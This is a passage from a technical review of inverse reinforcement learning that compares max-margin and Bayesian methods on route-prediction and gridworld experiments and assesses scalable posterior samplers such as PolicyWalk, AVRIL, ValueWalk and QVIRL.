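- the driver hates the ring road and always picks the worst option, or
- the driver has no preferences and takes the ring road whatever the reward is.

The three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so demonstrations in other environments can't distinguish them, though such demonstrations can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL.

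Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A planner that ignores the reward takes hardly more code than the policy itself, and so does one that greedily maximizes a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost no code, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite. The explanation people would consider reasonable is probably longer than these degenerate ones because it has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

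The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex, which is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments about human psychology. The other parts are stronger. Any reward can trivially be paired with a planner that fits the behavior, and the result about opposite rewards requires only a programming language in which reversing a sign takes little code.

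Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and how irrational they are, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set. Existing methods already make some of them. For instance, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's gamma prior on $\beta$ allows only positive values, which for a single choice excludes the driver who always picks the worst option. Other researchers have inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with preferences. Another approach starts with a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour. These methods may work well, but only if their assumptions about people are roughly right, which more demonstrations of the same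 kind can't confirm.

### Protecting the imitation or the reward

A margin method's weaker assumptions help it imitate the demonstrator much more than they help it learn the right reward. MMP's hinge loss limits how far the planned routes stray from the demonstrated ones, whatever the demonstrator's reasons for choosing them. MMP copies the short-sighted driver correctly because its planner also takes the ring road. However, this bound is weak when MMP fits the demonstrations poorly. If the demonstrations conflict, as with the driver who responds to the weather, the hinge loss stays high.

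Nothing comparable holds for the reward. MMP cannot represent a demonstrator who wanted something else and failed to get it, so it learns any consistent error as a preference. If the town later builds a new route that joins the ring road at its second stretch, a planner using the learned weights may choose it, even though the driver would hate it.

A Boltzmann learner makes the same mistake with great confidence, which could lead someone to act on the reward without checking it. Its advantage is that an analyst can test and change its assumptions. The likelihood predicts how often the driver will take each route at each junction, which the analyst can compare with the record, whereas MMP predicts no frequencies. If the analyst suspects the driver is short-sighted, they can replace $Q^*$ in the likelihood with a value computed only one road ahead and keep the rest of the method. The ten ring-road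 trips would then provide no evidence about the second stretch, so the posterior there would stay as wide as the prior.

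## What have direct comparisons found?

Few experiments compare the two families directly. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Choi and Kim (2011) each tested a posterior over rewards against a max-margin method on simulated problems. The two large tests on real routes use the likelihood from Bayesian IRL but fit a single reward, so they can't show whether keeping a distribution over rewards helps.

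### Random MDPs with imperfect demonstrators

Ramachandran and Amir compared Bayesian IRL with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, drawing each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect demonstrators. One used Q-learning, which estimates $Q^*$ by trial and error, and learned a nearly optimal policy. The other maximized its reward over slightly too few steps to act optimally. The Bayesian learner also had the wrong prior, which was uniform instead of Gaussian.

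Bayesian IRL did substantially better on both measures, the Euclidean distance from the true rewards and the policy loss summed over all states. The paper gives these results only as curves. Ramachandran and Amir also checked the posterior on a 16-state MDP by comparing rewards sampled from it with randomly generated rewards that had led to the same trajectory. The two sets looked very similar for the two states they plotted.

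The policy loss is better evidence than the reward distance, which depends heavily on the scale of the learned rewards. Suppose the true rewards of 1,000 states have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner that guesses zero everywhere is at a distance of about 32 from the true rewards, and one that guesses 1 or −1 at random is at about 45, although neither has learned anything. A posterior mean under a symmetric prior stays near zero where the data are uninformative, while Ng and Russell's linear program tends to push rewards to the maximum size allowed. This difference in scale alone could give Bayesian IRL a smaller reward distance.

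Even the policy loss doesn't show that a distribution over rewards works better than a single reward. Ng and Russell's linear program assumes an optimal demonstrator, but both demonstrators made mistakes. The experiment didn't include a single reward fitted with the Boltzmann likelihood, which might have done as well. It also left out MMP, which had appeared a year earlier and allows for mistakes, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

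### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their MDP had over 300,000 road segments as states and described each path with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They discarded trips that were too short or too noisy, or that went in circles, then trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 80% (7,403 trips). Each model predicted the route from its start and destination.

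| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| MMP | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action model fits a single set of weights using the Boltzmann likelihood of Bayesian IRL. Both of its rows use these weights, but the second ignores the action probabilities and plans the lowest-cost route, as MMP does. That row and MMP therefore share the same data, features and type of planner, and differ only in how training scores the weights. The likelihood beats MMP by 2.45 percentage points of distance, and MaxEnt, which avoids label bias, adds another 1.05.

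Ziebart and colleagues found that MaxEnt's improvements over the other models were statistically significant at the 1% level. Based on the difference in log-probability, MaxEnt gave a typical route about 2.9 times the probability that the action model did. Some of this difference could be an artefact. To save time, they fitted MaxEnt within a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which put the action model at a disadvantage if it had to spread its probability over all paths. But MaxEnt might have done better with a more exact algorithm. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the 2008 algorithm as approximate and reports that exact versions learn better rewards.

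### Ten trajectories in a gridworld

Choi and Kim used grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells, where 30% of moves went in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions, each with its own reward weight. The learner saw ten trajectories of 50 steps from an optimal demonstrator. The table gives the distance between the learned and true weights, and the value that the learned policy lost under the true weights, averaged over ten sets of demonstrations.

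| Method | Distance, 36 weights | Value loss, 36 weights | Distance, 256 weights | Value loss, 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMP | 0.85 | 10.74 | 1.61 | 10.59 |
| MaxEnt | 6.05 | 0.33 | 15.48 | 2.22 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 3.27 | 1.38 | 7.89 | 2.24 |
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| MAP, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 | 10.50 | 1.34 |
| MAP, Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 | 1.62 | 0.77 |

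MMP learned weights close to the true ones but lost far more value than any other method in the table. Choi and Kim attribute the lost value to the small amount of data, and the closeness of the weights to the prior, since MMP's penalty on squared weights acts like the Gaussian distribution from which they drew the true weights.

Simple arithmetic suggests that the small distances mean very little. If there are $d$ true weights with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, a learner that guesses zero for all of them is typically about $\sigma\sqrt d$ from them. The paper gives the variance as 0.1, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.32, but the results fit $\sigma = 0.1$ much better.

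| Number of weights | Zero guess, if the variance is 0.1 | Zero guess, if the standard deviation is 0.1 | MMP's reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 2.53 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 144 | 3.79 | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| 256 | 5.06 | 1.60 | 1.61 |
| 576 | 7.59 | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| 1,024 | 10.12 | 3.20 | 3.17 |

The stated variance is also hard to reconcile with the reported errors. With 1,024 weights, every cell has its own reward, and ten trajectories of 50 steps can visit at most 500 cells. If the variance were 0.1, guessing zero for the remaining 524 cells would alone produce an error of about 7.2. MMP and the MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior both had errors of at most 3.17, which would have required quite precise knowledge of rewards in cells the demonstrator never entered. Most likely, 0.1 was the standard deviation.

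In that case, MMP got no closer to the true weights than a learner that ignored the demonstrations. Its weights may have been close to zero. Without its loss function, MMP has zero as its only solution when the values are exact (see the section on special cases). Choi and Kim analyse this version in the same paper but don't specify which version they ran. The value loss also suggests that the planner had little guidance. With a standard deviation of 0.1, staying in the best of 36 regions forever would earn about 21, and MMP lost about half that much.

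The distance between learned and true weights is a bad way to rank these methods because it favours small weights. In the 36-weight problem, MaxEnt's weights were seven times as far from the true weights as MMP's, but its policy lost only 0.33.

The same experiment compares the posterior mean with the MAP estimate under the same prior and likelihood. Choi and Kim report that the MAP estimate was consistently better on both measures, and it did lose less value in seven of the eight pairs. With a uniform prior, however, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings with results for both, as we might expect from an estimate that minimizes expected squared error.

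The value losses are more surprising, since Theorem 3 implies that planning with the posterior mean should do best on average if the model is right. With the Gaussian prior, the posterior mean did worse than the MAP estimate every time. As in the five-state chain, $\beta$ may have been too low for an optimal demonstrator. The sampler may also have stopped before it converged, or ten sets of demonstrations may have been too few.

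Choi and Kim's second test, a simplified car race with 3,150 states, shows how a modest error in the weights can change behaviour. The demonstrator gave reaching the goal a weight of 1 and driving fast a weight of 0.1. The posterior mean for the speed weight was 0.32 and the MAP estimate was 0.29. As a result, the learned policies spent longer driving fast around the track before finishing. The demonstrator took 20 steps on average, the MAP policy took 25 and the posterior-mean policy took 33. Both methods succeeded with a second demonstrator who preferred to drive slowly.

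Random rewards, as in the 2007 and 2011 experiments, may also make IRL look too easy. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner can often do well on such problems just by finding the goal. They also tested a sailing problem with a huge penalty for heading into the wind, using 5,120 demonstrated trajectories. A single reward fitted with the Boltzmann likelihood matched the demonstrator's total reward of −11.76, while policy matching, which uses a squared-error measure of fit, got −1,630. Yet policy matching chose the demonstrator's action in 91% of states, close to the likelihood's 94%. A few wrong turns into the wind caused most of the loss. They didn't test a max-margin method, but the result shows that the measure of fit can greatly affect performance even without a margin.

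### Google Maps

The largest comparison is by Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They used de-identified trips people took while navigating with Google Maps. Because training a worldwide model took so much computation, they compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, with 360,000 test trips. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the route exactly.

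Every learned model started from a hand-tuned baseline that combined predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. This baseline got 42.7% of driving routes right. The comparison used the MAP form of Bayesian IRL and the LEARCH form of MMP.

| Reward model | MMP | Bayesian IRL (MAP) | MaxEnt | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
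| Neural network | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Separate reward for each connection in the road graph | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate rewards | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

MMP came last with every reward model, and with two of them it did slightly worse than the baseline it started from. It trailed Bayesian IRL by 0.5 to 3.8 percentage points. With this many trips, the standard error of a difference is about 0.12 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Poor tuning might explain part of it, because MMP's accuracy fell when the researchers added a neural network to the separate rewards, even though the larger model could have represented the same solution.

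Bayesian IRL and MaxEnt were much closer, and neither was consistently ahead. On routes for mopeds and other two-wheelers, Bayesian IRL's best model got 55.5% right and MaxEnt's got 54.9%, so MaxEnt's advantage on taxi routes doesn't seem to be general. The reward model often mattered more than the method. Replacing the linear reward with the largest model improved Bayesian IRL by 4.6 points on driving routes.

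Receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP) is Barnes and colleagues' own method, and the other three are special cases of it. RHIP first uses a fast planner to find the best route to the destination from every point, then applies $H$ rounds of the soft value updates described in the previous section. The resulting model chooses randomly for the first $H$ steps, with better routes more likely, and then follows the best route. Setting $H = 0$ gives MMP if the reward includes the margin terms, $H = 1$ gives the likelihood of Bayesian IRL, and an unlimited $H$ gives MaxEnt.

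The most accurate setting was $H = 10$, which also trained 70% faster than MaxEnt. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider many possible paths nearby and simplify the rest of the journey. The accuracy results support this idea only weakly. RHIP beat the next-best method by 0.23 points on driving routes ($p = 0.051$) and 0.18 points on two-wheeler routes ($p = 0.122$), and it had an extra setting to tune.

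RHIP was also the only IRL method in the study that was trained worldwide, so there are no worldwide results for MMP, Bayesian IRL or MaxEnt. On the worldwide road network, which has about 200 million states, RHIP predicted 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline.

Higher accuracy didn't always come with better probabilities. With separate rewards for each connection instead of a linear reward, Bayesian IRL predicted more driving routes exactly (accuracy rose from 45.2% to 49.0%) but gave the real routes far less probability overall (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, rose from 3.9 to 26.8). Someone who wants to know how likely each route is might prefer the linear reward.

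### Likelihood, prior, margin or data?

The results on taxi routes and Google Maps favour a probability model of choices over MMP's hinge loss. Choi and Kim's experiment is the only one here that isolates the effect of averaging over the posterior, and averaging mostly made the policy worse. Their demonstrator was optimal, so the result is weak evidence about demonstrators who make mistakes.

The effect of the prior is clearest in Choi and Kim's MAP estimates. Replacing the uniform prior with the Gaussian one reduced the value loss in five of six settings. With 1,024 weights the loss fell from 2.17 to 0.87, but with 36 weights it rose from 0.13 to 0.16. The prior seems to matter more when there are many weights to learn from the same ten trajectories. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the distribution that produced the true weights would be unknown.

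A shortage of data may have hurt MMP in the gridworlds, as Choi and Kim suggest, but it is unlikely to be the main problem on Google Maps, where the full dataset had 110 million training routes. The hinge loss can also fail to pick the most popular option when there are three or more, as the car-park example showed, and more data doesn't fix this. A road network offers a huge number of routes, so this weakness could explain some of MMP's shortfall on Google Maps.

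A later comparison on language models, where each choice has only two options, fits this explanation. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 pairs of responses, one from an original model and one from a version trained to be less toxic. They then fitted a reward that favoured the less toxic model's responses, using either a hinge loss or the softmax loss they call maximum-entropy IRL. The softmax loss had the better F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms (0.760 against 0.747). The hinge loss ranked responses slightly better (an AUC of 0.894 against 0.885, where 1 is perfect) and came closer to the true reward on a distance measure that ignores scale and constant shifts (0.686 against 0.709). The margin therefore had no clear disadvantage here, although the task also differs from route planning in many other ways.

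## How large a problem can Bayesian inference over rewards handle?

Bayesian IRL can now learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, but researchers have compared the newest method's posterior with a reliable reference only on grids of up to 64 cells. The main obstacle to larger problems is planning. To compute the Boltzmann likelihood of a candidate reward, the learner needs $Q^*$ for every action in each state the demonstrator visited, which means solving a planning problem. It has to do this again for each new candidate, and estimating a posterior can require thousands of candidates.

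MMP also plans at every update, once per training example, but its planner only has to find the best route, not the value of every alternative. MMP stops once it has optimized a single set of weights, whereas a Bayesian learner has to keep sampling until its samples represent all the plausible rewards.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir sample from the posterior with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It takes a random walk through the possible rewards, arranged so that in the long run it visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk moves on a grid of reward vectors:

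1. Pick a random reward $R$ on the grid and find its optimal policy $\pi$ by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward $\tilde R$ at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under $\tilde R$ if the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards.
4. If some action beats the one $\pi$ chooses, run policy iteration again, starting from $\pi$.
5. Move to $\tilde R$ with probability $\min(1, P(\tilde R)/P(R))$, where $P$ is the posterior density. Otherwise stay at $R$ and count it again. Return to step 2.

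The average of the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean. Steps 3 and 4 save computation because the values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward, and because a small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy only slightly, if at all.

In the small town, suppose the walk's current reward is 1 for the car park and −1 for the high street, and the proposal raises the high street's reward to −0.75. Taking the high street is now worth 7.43 and taking the ring road 7.29, so step 4 switches the policy. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of a ring-road trip falls from 0.52 to 0.47. Under a uniform prior, the walk accepts the move with probability 0.89 if the learner has seen one ring-road trip, and 0.32 if it has seen ten.

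Such small moves make successive samples nearly identical. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples with PolicyWalk on a nine-state grid, compared with 1,000 with samplers that take longer steps.

### The rapid-mixing theorem

A walk's mixing time is the number of steps it needs before its position no longer depends on where it started. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with $N$ states and a uniform prior over rewards, PolicyWalk gets within $\epsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\epsilon)$ steps. The theorem requires the largest allowed reward, $R_{\max}$, to shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

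The proof relies on a general result about random walks in a cube. The walk mixes quickly if the logarithm of the density is close to concave, so that no deep valleys separate its peaks. If $b$ is the largest possible departure from concavity, the bound on the number of steps contains a factor of $e^{2b}$. With one observed action per state, the proof gives

$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

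When $R_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/N$, the two factors of $N$ cancel and $b$ stays constant. The proof omits the Boltzmann denominator from the posterior, but including it changes only the constants.

The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the size of the rewards, so the condition limits how strongly the model can favour one action over another. In a town with 1,000 places, the condition might restrict each reward to between −0.001 and 0.001. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, two actions in the same state could then differ in $Q^*$ by at most 0.018, so no allowed reward could give one of two roads a probability above 50.5%. Ramachandran and Amir say that the condition is "not really a restriction", since the learner can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but this doesn't change the likelihood used to infer the reward.

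The likelihood is then almost flat. After ten ring-road trips, the posterior mean for the high street would be about −0.0000015, with a standard deviation of about 0.0006. The learner would need roughly 150,000 independent samples just to reduce the sampling error to the size of the mean. Multiplying the result by 1,000 would not help, because it would enlarge the mean and the sampling error equally.

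Shrinking the rewards with $\beta$ fixed amounts to assuming a less reliable demonstrator. The learner could raise $\beta$ to compensate, but then $\beta R_{\max}$ stays constant and $b$ grows in proportion to $N$. With $\beta R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound contains a factor of $e^{40N}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for the five-state town. PolicyWalk may be far faster in practice, since this is only an upper bound, but the theorem guarantees fast sampling only when each of the demonstrator's choices gives almost no information about the reward.

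Adding processors speeds up inference only up to a point. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, split a related sampler across parallel workers. This sampler also sorts demonstrations from several people into groups with different rewards. On a 100-state grid, eight workers ran 4.8 times as fast as one, but 16 ran only 4.0 times as fast. Grouping accuracy (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) also fell from 0.80 with one worker to 0.14 with eight, because the workers' copies of the same group diverged. Merging the copies better should fix the accuracy, but the sampler would still have to plan for every candidate reward.

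### Starting from Q*

A learner can avoid this planning by proposing values of $Q^*$ and computing the reward from them. This uses the earlier equation linking rewards to $Q^*$, known as the inverse Bellman equation:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

In the town, if the proposed values are 8 for the high street and 10 for the car park, the high street's reward is $8 - 0.9 \times 10 = -1$. Computing values from rewards is harder, because the value of each place depends on everything the driver can reach from it. The learner can put the proposed $Q^*$ directly into the Boltzmann likelihood, and it needs the reward only to evaluate the prior.

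### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimization. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. In their method, AVRIL, a neural network gives the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q$ for each reward. A second network gives a single function $Q$. For each observed step from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, training maximizes

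$$\ln \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q(s,b)}} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big) \;+\; \lambda \ln q\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')\big)$$

The first term fits $Q$ to the demonstrator's choices. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. The third makes the reward implied by $Q$ probable under $q$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

AVRIL trains both networks together, without solving a separate planning problem. On intensive-care records, it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods Chan and van der Schaar tested, including a neural version of max-margin IRL. The records contain no true reward, so this result shows how well AVRIL imitates doctors, but not whether its posterior over rewards is accurate.

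Chan and van der Schaar themselves call learning a single policy alongside a whole distribution over rewards "theoretically suspect", because each $Q$-function belongs to one reward. The objective shows what happens to the uncertainty. Suppose the prior is a standard normal distribution and the implied reward at some step is zero. The terms that contain the variance $v$ of $q$ are then

$$\tfrac12 \ln v - \tfrac12 v - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln v$$

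which is largest at $v = 1 - \lambda$. The standard deviation is 0.95 if $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.32 if $\lambda = 0.9$, and it collapses to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Seeing the same step a thousand times makes no difference, because each repetition adds the same terms again. The width of AVRIL's posterior at that step therefore reflects a setting chosen by the engineer instead of the amount of evidence.

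Experiments show the same sensitivity. On a nine-state grid, Bajgar and colleagues (2026) found that with $\lambda = 0.1$, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the standard deviation fell below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request.

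### ValueWalk

ValueWalk, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, returns to MCMC but samples whole vectors of $Q^*$ values. For each vector, it computes the reward, then multiplies the prior density of that reward by the likelihood and by a determinant. The determinant is needed because equal volumes in the space of $Q^*$ values can correspond to unequal volumes in the space of rewards. In the town, the only loop is the parked car's, so the determinant is always 0.1 and cancels. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant made little difference in practice.

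These calculations are differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the posterior's gradient to propose distant points that are still probable. Bajgar and colleagues also ran PolicyWalk with HMC to separate the effects of the two improvements. The table gives the seconds each method needed per effective sample, which is a set of correlated samples as informative as one independent sample.

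| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes. HMC accounts for a factor of about 13 in this speedup, and working with $Q^*$ for a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the researchers used statistical tests to compare the two methods' samples and found no significant difference between their posteriors.

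For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates $Q^*$. This version is less exact. Its published algorithm omits the determinant, and the experiments used a single observed next state instead of the average over possible next states. For example, if a closed lane happened to divert the driver, the learner would treat the effect of the diversion as part of the reward for choosing that road.

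ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to approach the expert's performance on three control tasks, including Lunar Lander, which involves landing a simulated spacecraft. After one Lunar Lander demonstration, AVRIL gave the expert's actions in unseen trajectories an average log-probability of about −10, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00005, even though there were only four possible actions. ValueWalk avoided such extreme overconfidence, but it took 2 to 19 hours to train, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

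### QVIRL

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), from Bajgar and colleagues (August 2026), tries to combine AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's uncertainty estimates. It fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the $Q^*$ values. A neural network takes a state and an action and returns the mean and standard deviation of $Q^*$, plus a short embedding vector. State–action pairs with similar embeddings have highly correlated values.

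The learner needs the correlations because it can infer differences between actions' values from choices much better than it can infer their overall levels. Suppose the values of the ring road and the high street each have a standard deviation of 3. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 4.2. If their correlation is 0.98, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.6, so the learner can be fairly sure which road the driver prefers without knowing how much either is worth.

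To get a distribution over rewards, QVIRL has to put the Gaussian through the inverse Bellman equation. The difficulty is the maximum over the next actions, because the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method that Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the mean of the maximum is

$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu) + \mu_2\Phi(-\nu) + \omega\,\varphi(\nu), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega}$$

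where $\omega$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. A similar formula gives the variance. QVIRL replaces the maximum with a Gaussian that has this mean and variance, then repeats the step for the third action, and so on.

For example, if two next actions have independent standard normal values, their maximum has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. Clark's method gets both right, but not the skew. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler approximation, which uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean. In this example, it would give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the reward one step earlier would be 0.51 too high. The error disappears when one next action is clearly best, so this approximation is worst where the learner is most uncertain about what to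 do next.

The likelihood needs an approximation too, since the average of a softmax over a Gaussian has no known exact formula. QVIRL divides each difference in means by a factor that grows with the uncertainty about that difference, which moves the predicted probabilities towards equality. In small environments, training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{(s,a)} \ln \bar p(a \mid s) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_R \,\|\, p_R\big)$$

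where $\bar p$ is the averaged probability of an observed action, $q_R$ is the implied distribution over rewards and $p_R$ is the prior.

This loss can leave the posterior much too wide when the learner sees the same choice many times. Standard variational inference averages the log-probability over the distribution, whereas QVIRL takes the log of the average probability. For the driver who chooses car park $a$ on 60% of days, with a standard normal prior on the difference in reward, the true posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02 after 10,000 days. But any Gaussian that predicts a 60% share on average fits QVIRL's first term equally well, so minimising the KL term gives the one closest to the prior, with a standard deviation of about 0.98.

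### How accurate is QVIRL's posterior?

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 by 8 grids, using 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the reference. Each method received five five-step demonstrations and the true $\beta$. They used a version of AVRIL that has access to the transition probabilities, and tuned its $\lambda$ on separate grids. The returns below are for policies planned with the posterior mean, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

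| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Average log density of true rewards | Distance from ValueWalk's action probabilities | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | −2.43 | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | −2.44 | 0.21 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −7.57 | 0.25 | −22.2 |

AVRIL is clearly overconfident. QVIRL does far better, but a cautious method can easily score well on the first two columns. The true rewards came from the same prior the learners used, so a learner that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also get about 90% of the true rewards inside its interval. Its average log density would be about −2.52, not much below QVIRL's. QVIRL's predicted action probabilities are also almost as far from ValueWalk's as AVRIL's are. With at most 25 observed steps spread over 64 states, this test would hardly show whether a posterior fails to narrow as evidence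 accumulates.

QVIRL's return is better evidence that its mean is useful, since it is within five points of ValueWalk's return. The extremes of QVIRL's distribution seem less accurate. Bajgar and colleagues tried planning for the worst 10% of rewards under each method's posterior. This raised QVIRL's score on those cases only from 49.0 to 49.7 and lowered its average return from 106 to 90, both judged by ValueWalk's posterior.

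### Larger tasks

Lunar Lander describes each state with eight numbers, and the highway task, in which a car has to move through traffic, uses 25. Across ten runs, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations to reach expert-like returns than AVRIL, behaviour cloning (which copies actions directly) and IQ-Learn (which learns a single $Q$-function), and it varied less between runs. The advantage disappeared with more data, as every method matched the expert with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and three on the highway task.

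Nobody has a reference posterior for these tasks, and QVIRL needs further approximations on them. It compares the posterior with the prior only at sampled states, and it uses one observed next state instead of an average over next states. It also needs a hand-chosen weight on the KL term, so an engineer's setting again affects the posterior's width. On both tasks, training adjusts the prior's scale and smoothness along with the posterior, so the prior no longer represents only assumptions made before seeing the data.

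For the Atari games, Bajgar and colleagues gave each method 20 demonstrations. The table shows the average game score and the log-likelihood of the expert's actions in unseen demonstrations.

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
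| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL plays about as well as IQ-Learn, given the spread between runs, and is much less overconfident than the other methods. Its probabilities are still poor. If the log-likelihoods are averages per action, guessing uniformly among the six actions normally available in each game would score −1.79, better than QVIRL's score in both games.

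QVIRL took about 90 minutes on one graphics processor for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders. Point-estimate IRL has handled far more data. The Google Maps system used 110 million training routes and 1.4 years of processor time to fit a single reward.

Working with $Q^*$ could be an obstacle at that scale. A driver's reward for each road can stay the same whatever the destination, but $Q^*$ changes with the destination. If every value is stored separately, the number of rewards grows in proportion to the number of places, while the number of $Q^*$ values grows with the square of the number of places. The Google Maps team avoided learning $Q$-functions for this reason. QVIRL's network could share information between destinations, but it would still have to learn how $Q^*$ varies with the destination.

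## What can a distribution over rewards be used for?

By Theorem 3, an apprentice that only maximizes expected value can plan with the posterior mean reward and ignore the rest of the posterior. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this kind of argument assumes the agent can't learn any more about its reward. An apprentice that can ask for another demonstration, or let a person overrule it, needs to know how uncertain it is about the reward. Anyone who cares how badly a policy might turn out, as well as how it does on average, also needs to know this uncertainty.

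### Choosing which demonstration to request

The first section described two drivers who always took the ring road for different reasons. Both value the car park at 1, but the first dislikes the high street (−1) and the second enjoys each stretch of ring road (1). Suppose a learner considers the two rewards equally likely and can watch one more trip, either from the old junction or from a new one that also leads to the bypass. With $\beta = 1$, the first driver takes the ring road 52% of the time at the old junction, and the second takes it 71% of the time. At the new junction these rates fall to 24% and 55%, and the first driver usually takes the bypass.

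The learner can compare the two requests by their expected information gain, which is the expected drop in the entropy of its posterior. The gain is 0.094 bits for a trip from the new junction and 0.027 bits for a trip from the old one, so the learner should request a trip from the new junction. The mean reward alone isn't enough to make this choice, because if the posterior put all its probability on that reward, the expected gain from either trip would be zero.

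Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed an early rule of this type in 2009. Their learner asks what the demonstrator would do in the state where the policy varies most across rewards sampled from the posterior. But information about the reward isn't always useful. For example, a trip could reveal a lot about the driver's feelings towards a street that no sensible route uses. A later rule, ActiveVaR, is instead designed to reduce the risk of a large loss.

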